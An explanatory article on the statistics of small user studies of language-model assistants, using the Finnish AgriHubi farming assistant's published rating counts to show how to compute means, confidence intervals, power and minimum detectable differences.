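# Small user studies of language-model systems: what a few dozen rated responses can and cannot show

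## What a small user study measures, and one example in full

A language model is a computer program that has learned to write by processing a very large body of text. A chatbot or assistant combines a language model with written instructions (the prompt), a page where people type their questions, and often a set of documents to search. Teams that build assistants need to know whether their users will find the answers good. Many find out with a small user study, in which a few people, rarely more than fifty, try the assistant and score its answers.

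Most small user studies follow the same procedure. Users ask the system questions, get one response to each, and rate it, often from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The developers read the ratings and comments, change the system, and collect ratings again. Each period of collecting ratings is called a round, and each state of the system, with its model, prompts, document search and settings, is called a version. If the average rating is higher in the second round, the developers usually conclude that the new version is better.

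Study designs vary from team to team. *LLMartini* (2025) describes a platform for comparing and combining answers from several language models. In its study, 19 people used the platform as they naturally would for a week. Each had to send at least 70 requests and, after every request, mark at least one answer with a like or a dislike. Public bodies run such trials too. The Finnish city of Espoo (2026) had 20 testers from communications, human resources, finance and its project office compare a tailored GPT assistant, Microsoft Copilot and the city's existing intranet search between August 2025 and January 2026.

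A rating records a user's impression of a response, which can differ from how correct the response is. The Finnish group behind the example below ran into this problem in *Engineering RAG Systems for Real-World Applications* (2025), an earlier study with 100 participants. Many participants were not experts in the fields the systems covered, such as healthcare and cybersecurity, so their feedback mainly reflected what the systems were like to use. Users can also miss improvements that other tests detect. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making models better at inferring what a person believes and feels. In the study, 100 online participants ranked anonymised answers, and the paper concluded that the gains were often too subtle for users to notice.

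### How small is usual

Small samples have been normal in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, since long before chatbots. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) reviewed all 465 papers from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the field's main conference. The most common sample size was 12 people, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30. Caine found this in line with reports going back to 1983. In-person studies had a median of 15 participants, compared with 77 for remote ones. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021), a survey of accessibility research from 1994 to 2019, also found a median of 18.

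In a more recent count, *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) extracted statistics from 1,692 CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023 and found a higher median sample size of 40. They included only papers with statistical tests, though, and Caine had already found that such studies recruit more people than interview studies, so comparing the two medians doesn't reliably show how sample sizes changed over time.

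User studies of language-model systems are often small. Of the 48 papers that *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) covers, 25 include an evaluation with users, and the median number of participants is 12. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of tools that help people track and reflect on their moods. Of these, 27 had 25 or fewer participants, and only four had more than 100.

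The reasons for keeping studies small are mostly practical. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) lists the constraints as the supply of cases, time and money, which often result from the need for human review. According to Caine, researchers rarely admit in print that practical constraints limited their sample. They also rarely calculate beforehand how many people they need. Ortloff and colleagues cite a count in which researchers had done so for 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers.

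A study of 12 people can still be useful. Caine argues that there is no threshold at which a sample becomes big enough. Each additional participant adds something, but less than the one before. A handful of users can also expose a product's most obvious faults, which may be all a team wants from its first round. Measuring how much the product has improved is harder with so few users.

All of these surveys count people. A study of responses also has a number of ratings, which can be very different from the number of people. For example, the 19 users of LLMartini sent at least 1,330 requests in total.

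### The AgriHubi study

*Towards AI Evaluation in Domain-Specific RAG Systems* (Hasan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes AgriHubi, an assistant that answers farming questions in Finnish. A group at Tampere University built it using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each question, the system searches a collection of Finnish agricultural documents and passes the best-matching passages to a language model, which writes the answer from them. Most of the models the group used came from PORO, a family of open models with good Finnish.

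The developers went through eight iterations between January and August 2025. In the first three they assembled the document search, replaced a general-purpose model (Llama 3.2) that struggled with Finnish farming terms with PORO-34B, and opened the system to internal testers. In the fourth they added a five-point rating button under the answers. In the fifth they ran the first structured evaluation with outside users, in April, and collected 67 ratings, almost half of which were 1s and 2s. Users complained of missing details, weak factual grounding and inconsistent terminology, so the developers changed how the system searched its documents and split them into passages.

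The team then switched the model to PORO-2-8B in the sixth iteration and to the much larger PORO-2-70B in the seventh. In the eighth, it again reworked how the system retrieved passages, raised the maximum answer length from 700 to 2,000 tokens (word fragments), and translated the whole interface into Finnish. The second evaluation, in August, produced 47 ratings. Most of the answers in that round came from PORO-2-70B and some from PORO-2-8B.

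In both rounds, users asked their own questions about agriculture. ELY-keskus' *Tekoäly Hiilestä kiinni -ohjelman hyödyntämisessä ja tiedon jalkauttamisessa (TeHoava)*, a set of slides from the Finnish state agency that took part in the pilot, includes three sample questions that give an idea of the range. A farmer asks how to improve the structure of clay soil for growing potatoes sustainably. An adviser asks about the long-term effects of green manure on carbon storage and nutrient cycling in different Finnish soils. A researcher asks which ways of storing carbon are the most effective and cheapest in the climate of northern Finland, and how to compare the results.

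Hasan and colleagues published the full distribution of ratings, which is more than many such studies offer:

| Round | Rated 1 (poor) | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 (excellent) | All ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 15 (22%) | 16 (24%) | 17 (25%) | 17 (25%) | 2 (3%) | 67 |
| August 2025 | 9 (19%) | 9 (19%) | 15 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 10 (21%) | 47 |

They conclude that user ratings "improved markedly" between the rounds, citing a fall in the share of 1s and 2s from 46% to 38% and a rise in the share of 5s from 3% to 21%. In their August comments, users also praised clearer answers, more natural Finnish and better use of sources, though some still complained about errors on highly technical questions and weak answers in Swedish.

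The authors also state limitations. Samples of 67 and 47 were "insufficient for fine-grained statistical analysis". Response times varied with server load, which affected the ratings. They had no consistent evaluation process across the eight iterations, which made structured comparison difficult. They write that they kept the question topics similar to allow a direct comparison, but also that question types differed between the rounds and may have introduced "minor scoring bias". Both can be true, since two questions about potatoes share a topic even if one asks for a sowing date and the other for a ten-year plan, but the different question types still make the rounds harder to compare.

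Hasan and colleagues do not report how many people gave the ratings, or how many of those people farmed.

### From the table to a mean and its standard error

The paper contains counts and percentages but no means, so the means below, and every figure derived from them, are calculated from the published counts.

For April the sum is 15×1 + 16×2 + 17×3 + 17×4 + 2×5 = 176, and 176 divided by 67 gives a mean rating of 2.63. For August it is 138 divided by 47, or 2.94. The mean rose by 0.31 of a point. (Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which is a convention and not something that the users said.)

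The standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are. April's 67 ratings have a mean of 2.63, and their squared distances from it add up to 91.67. Dividing that sum by 66 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.18. The divisor is 66 rather than 67 because the ratings lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, though with this many ratings the correction hardly matters. August's standard deviation is larger, at 1.39, because users gave many more 5s than in April while still giving nine 1s.

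So far the figures describe only the 67 ratings that users gave. The team wants to know how the version would score with everyone it is meant for, on everything they would ask. The population is all the ratings those people would give to the responses they got, and the 67 ratings are a sample from it. Most ratings in the population will never be given, so the team can't calculate the population mean and uses the sample mean to estimate it.

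The accuracy of the estimate depends partly on luck. Another 67 questions in April might have been harder or easier, and other users might have been stricter or kinder. Even the same question from the same user might have been rated differently, since, as McKinney and colleagues point out, a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. The mean therefore varies from one sample to the next even when the system has not changed, which is called sampling variation. For example, if two of the ten users' 5s in August had been 1s, the mean for that round would have been 2.77 instead of 2.94.

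The standard error puts a number on this: it is the typical distance between the mean of a sample and the mean of the population. One might think that a team would have to repeat the study many times to learn it, but a single sample is enough to estimate it. The square of the standard deviation is the variance, and when ratings are independent of one another their variances add. The sum of n ratings therefore has n times the variance of one rating. Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves the variance of one rating over n. The square root of that is the standard error:

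standard error = standard deviation / √n

The standard error is 1.18 / √67 = 0.14 for April and 1.39 / √47 = 0.20 for August. People often confuse it with the standard deviation, which describes how much single ratings differ and would have stayed near 1.18 in April even with a thousand ratings. The standard error describes the uncertainty in the mean. It shrinks slowly as ratings accumulate, because it depends on the square root of their number, so the team would have needed 268 ratings instead of 67 to halve April's 0.14.

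The formula assumes that the ratings are independent and that the sample is drawn fairly from the population. Independence is doubtful when one person gives several ratings, and the formula does not correct for an unfair sample. If a team tests a farming assistant on its own colleagues, more ratings will only make its estimate of their opinions more precise. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in the studies they reviewed, where participants were mostly young adults from universities and only one study focused on people over 60.

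### Three questions for one score

Teams tend to want a single average to settle three separate matters. The AgriHubi paper contains a claim about each.

Hasan and colleagues judge that AgriHubi has gone from a prototype to a "usable decision-support tool". This is a claim about how good one version is for one population, so testing it takes one sample, an allowance for sampling variation and some idea of what score would be good enough. August's score of 2.94 is just under the middle of the scale, and the scale does not determine what score would meet a farmer's needs. The agency is more reserved about the pilot in its slides, concluding that at this early stage such tools work more as a sharper document search than as a source of direct advice.

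The claim that ratings improved markedly from the last version is about the difference between two population means, but the two rounds provide only sample means, each with its own error. Testing whether the observed difference of 0.31 is more than chance would produce takes a further calculation. A fair comparison also requires that both rounds drew on the same kinds of questions and the same kinds of people.

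Hasan and colleagues write that better retrieval, preprocessing and context construction improved the answers more than the switch to larger models did. In their internal tests, larger models gave better answers but more slowly. These findings need not conflict, but the August ratings cannot separate the effects of each change, because between April and August the team changed the model, the document search, the permitted length of answers and the interface. To separate the effect of the model from that of the search, the team would have needed ratings of the new model with the old search, or of the old model with the new search.

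## How precisely a few dozen ratings fix one score

April's mean of 2.63 has a standard error of 0.14. Researchers usually combine two such numbers into a confidence interval, a range around the mean that allows for sampling variation. The textbook interval for large samples extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean.

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve. According to the central limit theorem, the means of large samples roughly follow this curve around the population mean, however the individual ratings are distributed. Since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, the sample mean falls within 1.96 standard errors of the population mean in 95% of studies. In exactly those studies, the range 1.96 standard errors either side of the sample mean contains the population mean.

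### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is the method's long-run success rate. If the AgriHubi team could repeat its April study a thousand times, with new users and new questions from the same population, it would get a thousand intervals, and about 950 of them would contain the population mean. The team has only one interval and can't tell whether it is among the 950.

The true value is a fixed number, so a particular 95% interval either contains it or doesn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the belief that such an interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value among the common misinterpretations.

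The mistake is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret statistics, about 12 of them on confidence intervals. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a fictional 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. All six were false, but about 2% of participants recognised this, and the more experienced ones did no better. The test was strict, though, because many textbooks make one of the false statements, that we can be "95% confident" that the mean lies in the interval.

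The distinction matters most when a team knows something besides the ratings. Suppose five earlier versions of an assistant all scored about 2.5 in large studies, and a new version, with one changed sentence in its prompt, gets an interval of 3.4 to 4.6 from 12 ratings. The interval takes no account of the earlier versions, and few developers would be 95% sure that it contains the true mean, because such a small change rarely has such a large effect.

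A 95% confidence interval will contain the mean of a second study of the same size only about 83% of the time, not 95% as people expect, because the second mean has its own sampling error, as Greenland and colleagues explain. If the AgriHubi team had collected another 67 ratings of the unchanged April version, the new mean would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of falling outside the first interval.

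### A share of good responses

Teams often report the share of responses that users rated good, for example 4 or 5, instead of the mean rating. This share is also a mean, with good ratings recoded as 1 and the rest as 0. If p is the share and n is the number of ratings, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors.

If 12 of 30 responses are good, the share is 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089, and the textbook interval runs from 22.5% to 57.5%. The formula gives a sensible answer here, but it breaks down when the share is at or near 0% or 100%. If all 30 responses are good, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 30 ratings leave some uncertainty. (A later section covers what a sample without failures can establish.) When the share is close to 0% or 100%, the interval can include impossible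 values. In April, 2 of the 67 AgriHubi ratings were 5s, and the textbook interval for that share is −1.1% to 7.1%. With 30 ratings, this happens when one to three responses are good or one to three are not.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025; CLT stands for central limit theorem) shows both faults on a real test of 20 questions, in which a model must spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. For some models, the textbook interval shrank to a point or extended beyond the possible range.

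The trouble is that the formula takes its standard error from the observed share, which in a small sample may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by testing every possible true share in turn. For a candidate share θ, the standard error would be √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The interval keeps θ if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of it, and drops θ otherwise. Setting the distance between p and θ equal to exactly 1.96 standard errors and squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are the centre plus and minus the half-width:

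centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) )

For 12 out of 30, z²/n is 0.128. The centre is (0.400 + 0.064) / 1.128 = 0.411, and the half-width is 1.96 / 1.128 × √(0.0080 + 0.0011) = 0.165, so the Wilson interval runs from about 25% to 58%. Its centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed 40% because the formula in effect adds about two good and two bad ratings to the sample. The interval runs from 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30, and from 0.8% to 10.2% for April's two 5s.

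The table gives Wilson intervals, calculated with the same formula, for two observed shares:

| Ratings | If 40% are good | If 80% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% to 64% | 55% to 93% |
| 30 | 25% to 58% | 63% to 90% |
| 50 | 28% to 54% | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 31% to 50% | 71% to 87% |

Even with a hundred ratings, the interval around a share is 16 to 19 percentage points wide. Hasan and colleagues wrote that almost half of April's ratings were 1s and 2s (31 of 67). The Wilson interval for that share is 35% to 58%, so the true share could be little more than a third or a clear majority.

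Bayesian methods give a range that does have a 95% probability of containing the true share, provided the analyst first states how likely each possible share was before the ratings came in. This is called a prior distribution, and a common choice treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Combining that prior with the ratings gives a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1, with the parameters 1 + the number of good ratings and 1 + the number of other ratings. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves the 95% interval. For 12 good ratings out of 30, the parameters are 13 and 19, and the interval is 25% to 58%, the same as Wilson's to the nearest percentage point. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both.

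### The mean of a five-point scale

The standard error of a mean depends on the standard deviation, which also has to be estimated from the sample. April's 1.18 is one such estimate, and the fewer the ratings, the less reliable it is. Student's t distribution allows for this by having fatter tails than the normal distribution, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.00 for 67 ratings, 2.05 for 30 and 2.14 for 15.

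For April, the interval is 2.63 ± 2.00 × 0.144, or 2.34 to 2.91. For August, it is 2.94 ± 2.01 × 0.203, or 2.53 to 3.34. The August version could be below or above the middle of the scale, and its interval is too wide for the second decimal in 2.94 to be meaningful. It would be fairer to report "2.9, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 3.3, from 47 ratings".

With a standard deviation of 1.2, close to April's, the margin on either side of the mean would be 0.66 for 15 ratings, 0.45 for 30, 0.34 for 50 and 0.24 for 100. A team that wants a margin of 0.1 needs more than 550 ratings.

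The t interval is exact only if the individual ratings follow a normal distribution, and whole numbers from 1 to 5 never do. Researchers use simulation to check how much this matters, because it is hard to work out with algebra.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true value, generates thousands of samples based on it and calculates an interval from each. The proportion of these intervals that contain the true value is the interval's coverage. A 95% interval with 85% coverage misses the true value three times as often as it should.

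Bowyer and colleagues simulated independent questions with right or wrong answers. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated the experiment five times and calculated every kind of interval at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%.

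The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at all four sample sizes. The textbook interval fell well short, and even at 100 questions its 95% version covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short. It draws thousands of new samples of the same size from the collected ratings, allowing the same rating to come up more than once, and calculates the score of each. Its 95% interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these scores. The bootstrap can only reuse ratings that users gave, so if all 30 were good, every new sample is all good too and the interval again shrinks to a point.

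This design favours the Bayesian interval, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same distribution the interval uses as its prior, with every rate equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried true rates concentrated near the middle or towards one end, and fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. When the prior didn't match the true rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew.

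Statisticians had known about the textbook interval's problems for decades. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called its coverage "chaotic" and found that the usual rules for when it is safe to use are misleading. For small samples they recommended either the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval, which uses a slightly different prior.

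Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, studied samples of 15 to 100 and included ratings from 1 to 5, which Bowyer and colleagues did not. For shares, Arawjo used twelve true values from 2% to 98%. For ratings, the simulations covered 13 patterns, among them scores piled up at one end and users split between love and hate. Each combination of pattern and sample size got 2,000 simulated samples. The table shows the average coverage of 95% intervals for a single score:

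| Score and interval | 15 ratings | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, textbook | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Share, bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Share, Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Mean of 1–5 ratings, t interval | 94.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Mean of 1–5 ratings, bootstrap | 92.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

The very low figures for shares are partly due to the chosen true values, seven of which are at most 10% or at least 90%. If 98% of responses are good, a sample of 15 contains only good ones 74% of the time, and the textbook interval then shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the true value. On samples of 15 items from real benchmark results, where extreme shares were less of a problem, the textbook interval covered the true value 85% of the time and the Wilson interval 96%.

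On five-point ratings, the plain t interval did well, with coverage of at least 92.7% in every scenario. Arawjo prefers a variant called logit-t, which maps the rating scale onto one with no endpoints, computes the t interval there and converts the limits back. It was slightly narrower on average, with coverage of at least 93.8% in every scenario. It helps most when ratings cluster near 1 or 5. For AgriHubi, whose means are near the middle of the scale, the two intervals are practically the same.

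Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The evidence is overwhelming for shares but weaker for the mean of five-point ratings, where an ordinary bootstrap interval from 50 ratings had 94% coverage instead of 95%. However, its coverage fell to 83% in the worst scenario, and the t interval takes less work. Another version, the smooth bootstrap, maintained its coverage on ratings by producing intervals that were somewhat too wide, even at 100 ratings.

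The two papers agree on the main points but differ on the choice of interval and the minimum sample size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian and Wilson intervals equally for a single share. In Arawjo's simulations, a simple Bayesian interval also averaged about 95% coverage, but its coverage fell to 81% in the worst scenario, compared with 91% for Wilson's. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, uses Wilson intervals for shares and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Bowyer and colleagues set no minimum and tested samples as small as three. The limit of 15 is a judgement that Arawjo's simulations only loosely support. A Wilson interval for ten ratings is still valid, but too wide to be very informative.

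The t distribution suits means of five-point ratings but should not be used for shares. Bowyer and colleagues dismissed it as "clearly not useful" after testing it on the difference between two shares, where with very small samples the interval was wider than the whole range from 0 to 1. Arawjo also found that it worked poorly for a single share, where the t interval covered the true value only 72% of the time with 15 items.

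### What the interval leaves out

These coverage figures hold only if the sample is fair. Greenland and colleagues stress that the 95% applies only when every assumption behind the calculation is correct, and Lytsy and colleagues include the condition "in the absence of bias" in their definition. The simulations meet these conditions because the computer draws each rating independently from the right population. Neither an interval nor the standard error it is built on corrects for related ratings, which a later section covers, or for an unfair sample, such as one that misses unhappy users who leave without rating anything.

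Bias can also come from test conditions, such as the server load that affected AgriHubi's ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy traffic during the test lowered August's ratings by 0.4 of a point on average. That is about the same as the interval's margin of error, so only about half of the intervals from repeated studies like this one would contain the mean that the same version would get on a normal day. With 470 ratings collected under the same conditions, the interval would be about a third as wide and would almost never contain that mean.

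## How large a difference two rounds of ratings can detect

AgriHubi's mean rating was 0.31 points higher in August than in April. The calculations for this gain assume that the ratings are independent, as the intervals for the two means do, and that both rounds sampled the same kinds of questions and people. Later sections drop these assumptions.

### An interval for the gain

If two rounds are independent of each other, the variances of their means add up. The square root of the sum is the standard error of the difference:

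standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For AgriHubi, the standard error of the difference is √(0.144² + 0.203²) ≈ 0.25. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives this formula for two scores that come from different questions, as the April and August scores do. When both versions answer the same questions, the standard error is usually smaller, as a later section explains.

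The 95% interval for the gain is 0.309 ± 1.99 × 0.249, or −0.19 to +0.80. The ratings are consistent with a gain of up to 0.8 of a point, no gain, or a loss of up to 0.2, although values near the middle of the interval fit better than those near its ends. Hasan and colleagues may be right that the system improved, but the difference between their two means does not establish it. They considered their samples too small for fine-grained analysis, and the samples are also too small for this comparison.

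Requiring the two separate intervals not to overlap is too strict a test, because it adds the two margins of error directly instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. April's interval runs from 2.34 to 2.91 and August's from 2.53 to 3.34, so they overlap. They would have separated only at a gain of about 0.70, while the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gain reaches about 0.49.

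### Significance tests and p-values

A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. AgriHubi's gain is 0.309 / 0.249 = 1.24 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.22. If the April and August versions were equally good, about 22% of studies like this one would produce a gap of 0.31 or more.

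Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This happens exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes zero, so the interval shows both the result of the test and the range of plausible gains. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the two versions are equally good, so it can't be the probability that they are.

With a threshold of 0.05, a team will find a significant difference in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions. If it tests ten useless changes, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%. The 5% rate holds only if the team decides in advance how many ratings to collect. A team that keeps adding ratings until the p-value drops below 0.05 will eventually get a significant result, even if nothing has changed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of recommendations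 for experiments on how access to AI affects people's performance, recommends a threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. It also favors estimates with confidence intervals over yes-or-no verdicts. The second recommendation is more useful for a team with fifty ratings, which will rarely reach 0.005.

### Power and the minimum detectable difference

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. It depends on how large the true difference is compared with the standard error.

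Suppose the true gain is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Estimates from repeated studies scatter around it in a bell curve, and about half of them land below 1.96 and miss significance, so the power is 50%. To reach 80%, the usual target, the true gain has to be larger. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre, so the centre has to be at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a study would detect with 80% power:

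minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂)

Here n is the number of ratings in a round and SD is their standard deviation. For AgriHubi the result is 2.8 × 0.249 = 0.70. A true gain of that size would mean, for example, that users rated seven in ten answers a full point higher and the rest the same. Few single changes to a prompt or a document search raise ratings that much.

The smallest observed gain that would have been significant is lower, at about 0.49. Perugini, Gambarota and colleagues (2025), in *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values*, call this threshold the critical effect size. They recommend reporting it when researchers did not plan the sample size in advance, especially if the result was not significant. Both conditions apply to AgriHubi. A true gain of 0.49 would reach significance only about half the time, because about half of the estimates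 would fall below 0.49.

With standard deviations like AgriHubi's, detecting a true gain of 0.5 with 80% power would require about 105 ratings in each round, a gain of 0.3 would require 290, and a gain of 0.2 would require 650. Halving the difference quadruples the number of ratings needed. Adding ratings to the second round alone doesn't help much. Even with a million ratings in August, AgriHubi's 67 ratings from April would have kept the minimum detectable difference at 0.40.

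For shares of good responses, the standard deviation follows from the share itself, so two shares are enough to calculate the sample size. If p₁ and p₂ are the true shares in the two rounds and p̄ is their average, the number of ratings per round for 80% power is:

n = ( 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first square root comes from the null hypothesis, under which both rounds have the same share, and the second from the true shares.

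| Rise in the share of good responses | Ratings needed in each round |
|---|---|
| 40% to 80% | 23 |
| 40% to 70% | 42 |
| 40% to 60% | 97 |
| 40% to 50% | 388 |

The formula relies on the normal distribution, and tests designed for very small samples need a few more ratings than the first row gives. Still, about 25 ratings per round are enough to reliably detect that a team has repaired a badly broken assistant. Detecting a rise of ten percentage points, which would please most teams, takes about 390 ratings per round.

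### Why significant gains from small studies are too large

When a study has low power, only an estimate far above the true difference can reach significance, so nearly all significant estimates are exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin (2014) therefore argue in *Beyond Power Calculations* that reaching significance despite a small sample does not make a result more convincing.

Suppose a new version is truly 0.2 of a point better and the standard error is 0.25, as in the AgriHubi study. The power is then about 13%. An estimated gain has to be at least 0.49 to be significant, so any significant estimate would be at least about 2.4 times the true gain.

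Gelman and Carlin call the average factor of overestimation among significant results the exaggeration ratio, or type M error (M for magnitude). A type S error (S for sign) is a significant result in the wrong direction. The table applies their formulas to a standard error of 0.25:

| True gain | Power | Average exaggeration of significant results | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
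| 0.1 | 7% | 5.9 times | 13% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 3.1 times | 2% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 2.1 times | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 1.4 times | below 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 1.1 times | below 0.1% |

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 Americans, which reported that the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (56% against 48%, p = 0.015). Other research on the sex of newborns suggests that any true difference would be well under one point. They calculate that even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from this study would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. With a realistic difference of 0.3 points, the overstatement would be about 25-fold.

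The same thing happens to a team that keeps only the changes that reached significance. Each change appears to gain half a point or more, but much of that gain disappears when the team measures the finished version again. The developers may then blame their latest edit for a loss that never happened. Anyone who writes up only the rounds with large gains applies a similar filter, even without a formal test.

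In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues accept that selecting significant results inflates effects, but argue that the critical effect size, the smallest effect that would be significant, is a better warning than type S and type M errors. For AgriHubi it is 0.49, and calculating it requires no assumption about the true gain. Lakens and colleagues also prefer testing whether a gain exceeds some minimum to testing whether it differs from zero. In a blog post, *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens (2025) adds that type S errors make no sense as a concept. Gelman, replying below the post, still recommends type S and type M calculations for regular use, although he seldom needs them himself because he rarely selects results by significance. For a small user study, both approaches lead to the same advice, which is to ask, before believing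 a significant gain, whether a gain as large as the critical effect size was plausible in the first place.

### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

AgriHubi's p-value of 0.22 does not rule out a real improvement in the August version. If the true gain had been 0.3 of a point, 78% of studies of this size would have found no significant difference, and even with a true gain of 0.5, nearly half would have found none.

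A small study's low sensitivity matters most when a team hopes to find no difference, for instance because it wants to switch to a cheaper model. If the team compares ten ratings of each model and finds no significant difference, it has learned almost nothing, but the result seems to justify switching. Smaller studies produce this result more easily.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference that it would consider unimportant, and it has to do this before seeing the ratings. It then needs to reject two possibilities, that the new version is worse by more than the margin and that it is better by more than the margin. Each gets a one-sided test at the 5% level. Together they amount to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. (A 90% interval is enough because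 the true difference can only be outside the margin on one side at a time.)

AgriHubi's 90% interval runs from −0.10 to +0.72. With a margin of 0.3, the two versions fail the equivalence test, because the new one could easily be better by more than that. A team that only cares about losses can use just the lower limit, in what is called a non-inferiority test. That limit is −0.10, so if the two rounds were comparable, the August version was very probably not worse than April's by more than about a tenth of a point.

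If two versions are truly equal and their ratings have AgriHubi's standard deviations, a team would need about 320 ratings in each round for an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within a margin of 0.3. Detecting a gain of 0.3 would take slightly fewer ratings.

### What researchers found about human ratings

Concern about statistical power reached language-model research mainly through *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020). It covers 117 comparisons between a new model and its best competitor, taken from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference on language processing. All the comparisons used human ratings on a scale. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three raters per item.

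Card and colleagues estimated what such designs could detect by simulating studies with a known difference between two models and counting how often the planned test was significant. They used several large sets of real ratings to estimate how much raters vary in strictness and texts vary in quality. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80% power unless the difference was at least a fifth of the scale (0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5). Even in the datasets with less variation, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale (0.2 points) required ten or more raters per item. They concluded that many published human evaluations were too small to detect the improvements they were meant to find.

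The arithmetic still applies, although the models of 2019 are long obsolete. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reported later results that are more discouraging. Many tests lose further power by treating grades as evenly spaced numbers, as 68 of 85 recent papers did. One study estimated that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale for translations would take 10,000 flawless human judgments. The survey also points out that better models make the problem harder, since their outputs differ less often and more subtly.

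Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, were more hopeful and recommended test sets of about 50 articles. They had people rank news summaries by three models for 100 articles from each of three sources, then drew a thousand smaller samples from those rankings. Samples of 50 articles nearly always favoured the same model as the full 100. However, because the samples came from the same 100 articles, they show how well 50 articles agree with those 100, but not whether another 100 would have given the same winner. The models also differed a great deal. For one of the sources, people preferred GPT-4's summaries to those of StableLM, a small open model, 79% of the time.

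*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers, to calculate how many votes it takes to detect a preference with 90% power. If δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, the number is about 2.63/δ², not counting ties. By this formula, detecting a preference as strong as GPT-4's 79% win rate takes only about 30 judgments. Confirming StableLM's 54% win rate against the third model, FlanT5, would take more than 1,600, so 100 articles could not settle which of those two was better.

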